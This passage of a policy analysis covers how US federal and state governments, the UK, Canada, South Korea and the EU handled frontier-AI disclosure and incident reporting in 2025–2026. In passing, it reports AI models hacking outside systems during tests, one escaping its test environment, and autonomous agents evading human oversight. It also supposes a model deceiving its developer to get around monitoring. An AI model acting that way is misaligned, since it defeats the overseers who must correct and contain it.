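The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, went further than the Accord. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A court can enforce these demands, so they come closer than anything else in 2026 to the duty that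 Trump repealed. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices at particular companies and does not receive routine reports on new models.

An investigation of this kind may discourage detailed disclosure, because detailed claims about safeguards give the FTC more statements to test against a company's internal documents. A cautious lawyer might make the next system card vaguer, unless the FTC also treated important omissions as deceptive, which it sometimes does.

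### Whether developers now need permission

Trump's order of 2 June explicitly rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics from different political camps think the administration has created one anyway. The left-leaning Center for American Progress bases its case on three events. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market ten days after the order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. The administration then approved a general release, Axios reported on 8 July.

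*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, likewise describes an involuntary preapproval system. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this kind of process should become permanent.

The strongest evidence comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department and testified to a House committee in July. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). That answer gives developers a reason to come forward even without an explicit threat.

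A simple calculation shows how a voluntary process can become hard to refuse. Suppose that taking part delays a release by 30 days at a cost of D a day, and that refusing carries a probability q of an 18-day forced withdrawal at a cost of L a day. Taking part is cheaper when:

q > 30D / 18L

If a day of withdrawal costs four times as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the product, the developer should take part if q is above 0.42. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 0.17. Nobody can estimate q with any confidence, since no developer has publicly refused.

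The administration has reasonable arguments for voluntary terms. Its order attributes American progress to the removal of burdensome rules, and Trump fears that delays would help China. Kessler told the committee that more regulation did not mean more national security. Voluntary terms are also easier to update. The NSA can change its threshold when models improve, whereas better training methods were already making the threshold in Biden's order less useful. The administration may also have had little choice. According to an article in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a new law or an existing statute that allowed it, and the order cites no such statute.

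The legal basis for the June withdrawal is also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems with the letter. First, it covered foreign nationals from everywhere, but one rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. Second, export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export only if the technology is released to them, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or source code. The government could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, but existing rules don't treat that possibility as a release.

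A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, which might have given the Commerce Department firmer grounds for at least some restrictions. The department rescinded the rule under Trump in May 2025. Rescinding a predecessor's rule can therefore remove a power that the new government later wants, and tempt officials to stretch another law to replace it.

On balance, the critics are right about the effect on the largest developers. A company planning to release a model with strong hacking abilities must satisfy officials first or accept a serious risk of losing the product. It also lacks the protections that licensing laws usually provide, such as published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy". There is much less evidence about how the system treats other developers, because the public record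 mainly covers two companies' models in one summer.

### What the government keeps secret

The framework that the June order called for was ready by the start of August, but the administration has not published it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's reply to a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had requested the framework under freedom of information law. On 30 October, officials refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

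In twenty-eight of the records, officials tell AI companies which partners may use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before officials completed the framework. The latest is dated 17 September, weeks after the framework was complete.

The remaining record is a draft executive order of 24 May that includes a discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. The government cited this draft as its record on the legal authority for the framework, but it is more than two months older than the framework. Any later written analysis of the final terms was therefore not among the records officials found.

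The government argued that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists. Secrecy about the partners is easy to defend, because hackers might target an organisation with early access to a powerful model, but it is harder to justify withholding basic terms such as how long a review lasts and whether a company can challenge the result. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework's standards and requirements while withholding sensitive parts. Its 28 signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

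The public may also have lost access to CAISI's test results. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* relays reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. If so, the government was telling the public less about dangerous capabilities while learning more about them itself. Under Biden's order, the public at least knew what information the government wanted. In 2026, outsiders can see neither the terms on which developers hand over their models nor what officials find.

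The Center for American Progress worries that a president could abuse this secrecy, such as by giving his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It does not allege that this has happened, but because the partners' names are withheld, neither journalists nor most members of Congress could easily rule it out.

### Why policy turned in 2026

The change of president in 2025 cannot explain a policy turn that the same administration made sixteen months later. A staff change might have contributed, since David Sacks, a prominent opponent of AI regulation, had left his post as the president's AI and crypto czar by June. But Sacks was still advising Trump in September and praised the Accord, so his departure can't have removed his views from the White House.

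Advances in model capabilities fit the timing much better. Work on the order began within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the order deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, the danger Mythos was known for. An order driven by general worry about AI would probably have covered biological weapons or loss of control too. The Accord followed a summer in which models hacked outside systems during tests, and it calls on companies to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In both cases officials responded to a danger that companies had disclosed, so it is hard to know whether they would have acted on a similar model that its developer had kept quiet about.

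Security interests help explain the policy's form. The government gave the decisions to the NSA and classified the tests, which it would hardly have done if its main concern were informing the public. The security argument also weakened opposition, as Bauerle Danzman's study of investment screening would predict. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in an industry that had strongly backed Trump now longed for Biden-style regulation, yet OpenAI objected only mildly and did what officials asked. Security does not fully explain the policy, however. Dean Ball, a former Trump official quoted by Kahn, pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while it barred the British from using Fable 5.

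Company lobbying probably weakened the order. The period of government access fell from 90 days in the draft to 30, much closer to the 14 that some companies wanted. Trump gave China as his reason for cancelling the May event, but companies use the same argument, so it is unclear from his statement whether they persuaded him. Lobbying doesn't explain well why the order existed, and it explains the withdrawal of Fable 5 even less well. Companies also wanted different things. In September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, while Trump and Sacks favoured self-policing. The Accord was much closer to self-policing.

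Some observers saw the June controls as revenge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then declared it a "supply chain risk". The feud may explain why Anthropic got a compulsory letter without warning while OpenAI got a request, but it does not explain the wider policy. OpenAI had no such feud and still had to limit its launch, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks.

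Public pressure is hard to detect in the June order. Concern about AI in the Pew Research Center's surveys was almost the same in June 2026 as a year earlier. Trump also signed the order without a ceremony and the resulting framework was kept secret, which a president trying to please worried voters would have had little reason to do. Public pressure is easier to see in the Accord, which Trump signed in front of reporters five weeks before the midterm elections and days after the Quinnipiac University poll that found very strong support for guardrails. Mark Zuckerberg said afterwards that the Accord's purpose was to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. Voters also overwhelmingly supported making companies publish their safety test results, but the Accord did not require that. Public pressure may have affected when Trump acted and how visibly, but it had little apparent effect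 on what companies had to disclose.

Most plausibly, Mythos prompted the change in policy, security officials shaped it, and companies weakened its requirements. This account is weakest on the period between the cancelled signing of 21 May and the order of 2 June, when the administration might have been responding to companies, its own lawyers or both. The draft of 24 May would help settle this, but it is one of the 30 records that the government refuses to release.

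## How US legislatures have responded to public attention

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities. State legislatures acted first, though not always in response to public attention. California's governor vetoed the state's most famous AI bill, but a less publicized successor became law. Public attention helped defeat a clause in Congress that would have blocked such state laws, but it did not produce a federal one.

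### California's two bills

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted developers to prevent disasters as well as describe how they would prevent them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training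 compute, or 30 percent for a later violation.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed California's SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, along with Elon Musk and more than a hundred people from Hollywood. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

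In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His stated objection therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

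The contents of the bills explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not better than public attention does. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide how strict the framework is. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the largest developers opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047, although some trade associations still objected.

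SB 1047 had more famous supporters than SB 53, so attention from celebrities and newspapers was clearly not enough to make a bill law. The effect of voter attention is harder to judge because there was little of it. Google searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, weeks before the legislature passed SB 53, but Wiener had already added the bill's main disclosure duties in July.

Those duties appeared about three weeks after Bommasani and colleagues published the final version of the study Newsom had commissioned. SB 53 began the year as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener presented the July additions as following the study's recommendations. The text changed after the study and in the direction it recommended, which is fairly good evidence of influence. SB 1047 had already included published safety plans and incident reports,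 so the basic idea did not come from the study. The study may have mattered more to Newsom, who could sign a bill based on his own experts' advice without seeming to reverse himself. He also had a stronger case for state action by then, because President Trump had repealed the federal reporting duty.

### What the two state laws require

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's.

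| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
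| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In California, smaller developers of frontier models also have to publish a basic report with each new model and report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly learn about them from anonymised annual summaries that start in 2027.

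California's law counts the theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that broke out of a test and entered another company's computers without hurting anyone would not qualify on either ground. It could still qualify if it had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

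For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue. If disclosing an alarming result would cost the company $10 million in lost sales, concealing it would be cheaper even if a fine were certain. The law's whistleblower protections may influence developers more, because an employee who reports concealment can cause a scandal as well as a fine.

Both states had Democratic governors and legislatures throughout. The legislators passed the stricter bills and the governors blocked or softened them, so a state's AI law can depend heavily on who is governor even when the same party stays in power. Other states are following. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a bill on the transparency and accountability of the largest models, in May 2026.

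### The attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill contained a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Few people had noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had.

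The clause attracted much more attention in the Senate. State attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did many Republican governors, children's safety groups, musicians and people worried about catastrophic risks. Senator Ted Cruz, its main defender, tied it to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of singers. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

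The vote made senators' support for state AI laws look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove the clause once he knew he had lost. Four Republican opponents were enough to defeat it, because Democrats were united against it and Republicans had only 53 seats plus the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

Members of such a coalition need only prefer the status quo to the proposal. In a hypothetical chamber, 40 members want to block state laws, 25 want to keep laws that protect children, 20 object to federal interference in general and 15 want strict rules for frontier models. The last three groups defeat the proposal by 60 to 40. But if each then introduces its own bill and no other group supports it, none gets more than 25 votes. Leicht warned of this difficulty, which explains how a measure can lose 99–1 without anything replacing it.

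Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language, and their leaders looked for a way to add it to the annual defence bill. The final bill did not include it.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the constitutional right to free speech. This directly threatens laws like SB 53, though only a court could decide whether the free-speech objection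 has merit. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, so the order evidently did not deter her from enacting a law, and she had been negotiating its terms before Trump signed the order.

### Congress after the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, revived pre-emption in a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would freeze state laws about AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

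The two sponsors rewrote the parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, and leave states free to legislate on matters such as privacy and child safety. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won over the consumer group Public Knowledge.

That same week, a model from a leading developer escaped from its test environment. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the escape in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan and argued that incidents like it should not stay secret. But the sponsors had already spent weeks revising a public draft, so the escape can't have been the reason they wrote the bill. Kingdon's theory would predict that they would use a crisis to promote a proposal that was ready. Other members wrote proposals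 in response to events. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill, prompted by the incident, that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing automated AI development. That bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors.

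September's public warnings about rogue agents led to more proposals but no votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists three from senators with very different politics: Republican John Kennedy's kill switch, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley's safety bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

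Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. A week later, in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, Nix (2026) still found little agreement on what to do. The warnings had put AI on the agenda, but members, much like the coalition of 2025, agreed that something was wrong and disagreed about which laws to pass.

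### Three bills for a new Congress

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Within five weeks of the election, members put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

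| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs, Democrats, and Rep. Maloy, Republican |
| Main way officials learn about risks | Developers' published frameworks and incident reports | Review before the government approves a release | Incident reports, and government evaluators inside companies |
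| Who tests or verifies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | The government |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each advanced model | Yes |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to a pure disclosure law, and its July text gives the most detail. *Congress moves at tech pace* summarises its three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models and report incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Those above $5 billion and $10 billion respectively on those measures, about five companies, must also retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

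The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows heavily from California. Like SB 53, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. But it treats any loss of control over a frontier model, or any theft of a model's weights, as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. The escapes of summer 2026 would be much harder to leave out of a report under this definition of an incident than under California's.

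The July text also gives disclosure partial protection from a change of government. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports, so an uninterested administration in Washington would not be the only recipient. However, an under secretary appointed by the Commerce secretary would write the detailed rules. That official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the regulator could not cover dangerous models if better training methods brought them below the threshold.

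The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would change developers' incentive to disclose more than the paperwork they file. Under a reporting law, a developer may gain by saying little. If it needs approval before each release, withholding information would keep its product off the market, much as a drug company gains nothing by leaving trial results out of a licence application. The developer could still choose which results to emphasise, and would have a strong reason to make a dangerous model look safe.

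The SAFE AI Act relies least on voluntary company disclosures, because its evaluators would test models before developers used them, even internally. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but also to hide incidents unless the law adds a safe harbour. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties for violations and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

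Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. A different administration could be in charge of nearly all the enforcement, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

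### What could stop them

Bills from the present Congress expire when the new one begins on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and win votes from the other party. The morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) suggested that Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted.

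The bills have very few Republican sponsors so far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the July version. Trahan is still discussing the revised version with Obernolte, who has not formally sponsored it, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. Dropping pre-emption made the bills more acceptable to Democrats and state officials, but it also removed what many Republicans had wanted from a federal law. Committee review may cause further delay, because the House sent the July bill to two committees (Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology), and each can insist on its own changes.

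*How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also points to the president's veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank wary of regulation, treats the veto as useful. It argues that any bill has to satisfy an administration committed to light regulation, which gives Congress a reason to address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This argument may favour disclosure, because requirements to publish test results and report incidents interfere least with what developers build and so are the most likely to survive a negotiation with Trump. The argument is less persuasive in describing his administration as committed to light regulation, since in practice it already makes the largest developers wait for its approval. Trump might object to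 a licensing law mainly because it would bind officials to published rules.

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027. He thinks Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump after such a defeat, and that companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Congress already shows some signs of bipartisan cooperation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican are starting a House group on AI safety, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both houses modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946.

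Others doubt that Congress can do it. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative quoted in the same article, argues that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. The journalist Casey Newton worries about a different precedent, social media. As Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his argument, Congress promised to regulate social media after 2016 but never passed anything meaningful, which left the job to judges and juries. His comparison is a reason for caution about Hashim's forecast, because social media also had angry voters, hostile hearings and critics in both parties.

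### Whether AI decided the election

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes it at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) says it was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Newton cites prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as major reasons for the result, and also cites discontent over the administration's support for the AI industry.

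The ballot measures are the best evidence that some people voted on AI, because they dealt only with data centres. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions, according to Newsroom America. Candidates' victories are harder to interpret. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising an immediate halt to new data centres, and in Ohio Sherrod Brown defeated a senator he called "the face of data centers". But both were Democrats in an exceptionally good year for Democrats. Researchers would have to compare their gains with those of similar Democrats who hardly mentioned data centres to find out whether the issue helped. If both groups gained equally, campaigning on it made no visible difference. Even a clear effect would not show that voters supported disclosure.

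There is more evidence for influence in the other direction, although it is easy to exaggerate. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, seven weeks before the election, Senate negotiators were already working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That draft would also have overridden state laws, whereas none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The election therefore explains the retreat from pre-emption better than it explains the strictness of the new proposals, which probably owes more to the summer's incidents. Even the retreat had begun before the election, when Trahan and Obernolte narrowed their bill in July.

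Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which suggests investors thought the result mattered. But the fall is weak evidence of what they expected on disclosure, because limits on data centres would hurt profits far more than a duty to publish safety reports.

Politicians can also act on a mistaken view of why they won. Pro-AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, got very little for their money. Leading the Future, one of the best known, lost the only competitive race it entered. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear such groups less as a result. If he is right, the election could make a disclosure law more likely even if few people based their vote on AI.

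## How changes of government have affected AI rules in other countries

Several other governments changed while deciding what AI developers must disclose. Britain got a new governing party, Canada a new prime minister, South Korea a new president, and the European Union a new Parliament and Commission. China rewrote its rules several times under the same leader. President Trump's return to office put pressure on many of these governments at once, so it is harder to tell how much each country's own politics mattered.

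### The British institute and the missing bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test new models for dangerous capabilities, with developers taking part voluntarily. Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. After winning, it said in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, that it would seek to write such a law.

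Labour kept the institute but did not pass the law. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. The tests for dangerous capabilities continued, and developers still had no legal duty to report what they found.

Trump's return to office may have affected the UK's AI bill more than Labour's election did. That February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. They were also in a dispute with musicians and publishers over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, and by June they planned a larger bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons, so it could have passed a narrow disclosure law sooner.

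Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, with Labour still in power. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Days later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Ministers tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October.

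Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with regulations and industry consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly. In Smith's account, a developer could count as a critical supplier if a power company or data centre relied on its model. Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions, even if it was in another country. On either reading, much would depend on how ministers used the power, so a later government could make it stricter or let it lapse without repealing anything.

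The change of prime minister might explain this move, but the incidents of 2026 explain its content better. The Cabinet Office announcement deals mostly with autonomous agents that evade human oversight, which models had recently done in several companies' tests. Ministers attached the amendment to a nearly finished bill. Smith complains that this left Parliament about one day to examine the amendment.

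A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour majority, was still asking for much more. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any legal power to demand access to models. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it could lose some of its access if it campaigned for legal powers over them.

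In December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said this after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

On the available figures, the loss of access would probably be modest. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, it affected about 4 percent of releases. Europe's privacy and competition laws probably account for some of those. But companies might be more willing to withhold a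 model from Britain because it is a smaller market, so the comparison could understate the Act's effect.

### A Canadian bill and a Korean act

Canada and South Korea were both working on AI laws when their leaders lost power, about a month apart. Canada's bill died, but South Korea's still became law.

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to publish descriptions of "high-impact" AI systems and to notify a minister if one caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. In late 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. Critics objected that the bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations and that officials had consulted too few people before writing it.

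On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended its session and any unfinished government bills. The House of Commons can sometimes revive such bills in the next session, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the day before Parliament was due to return.

Carney's Liberals, the party that had written the AI bill, won that election. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the government would not simply bring the old bill back and would put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI. So the change of prime minister may have mattered even without a change of party. But by June Canada was in a trade dispute with the United States, which gave any prime minister a reason to put growth first. The bill had also spent more than a year and a half in committee, so it may already have been failing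 when the resignation ended it.

Canada's voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, published in September 2023, survived because it did not depend on Parliament. A bill that has not passed can be even more fragile than an informal promise, although informal promises are usually the easiest policies to abandon.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, and 260 of the 264 members present voted for it. The next day it also impeached the acting president.

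The Assembly's science committee had approved the bill in November, before martial law, so the timing does not support the idea that the crisis opened a policy window. Both main parties supported the bill, and the opposition already controlled the Assembly, so legislators did not need a functioning president to schedule the vote. Yoon had tried to ban the Assembly's activities by decree, but members voted to lift martial law within hours. In Canada, by contrast, the departing prime minister could lawfully stop all legislative work, which may explain more of the difference between the two countries than any Korean enthusiasm for AI rules.

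The Korean act requires developers of models above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. Lee Jae-myung, from the former opposition party, won the presidency in June 2025, and the act came into force on schedule in January 2026. His government kept the duties but promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's. Lee had also promised to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, so the delay in fines may reflect economic ambition more than any difference between his party and Yoon's.

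### European duties that survived the cuts

The EU finished its AI Act before its leadership changed in 2024. The European Parliament approved the act in March, three months before elections that moved the Parliament to the right, and a new Commission took office in December, again under Ursula von der Leyen.

The Act's strictest disclosure duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Korean and Californian thresholds. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model, test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on schedule in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

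In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems to people who said the systems had harmed them. The withdrawal ended that prospect of disclosure, but it did not remove any existing duty, because developers had never been subject to the directive.

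In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through an "omnibus" regulation, which the EU adopted in 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into regulated products such as medical devices got until August 2028, a year longer than before. The omnibus also gave the makers of existing systems more time to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission had wanted to exempt some companies from registering their systems in a public database, but national governments restored that duty in their negotiating position. The testing and reporting duties for the most capable models did not change.

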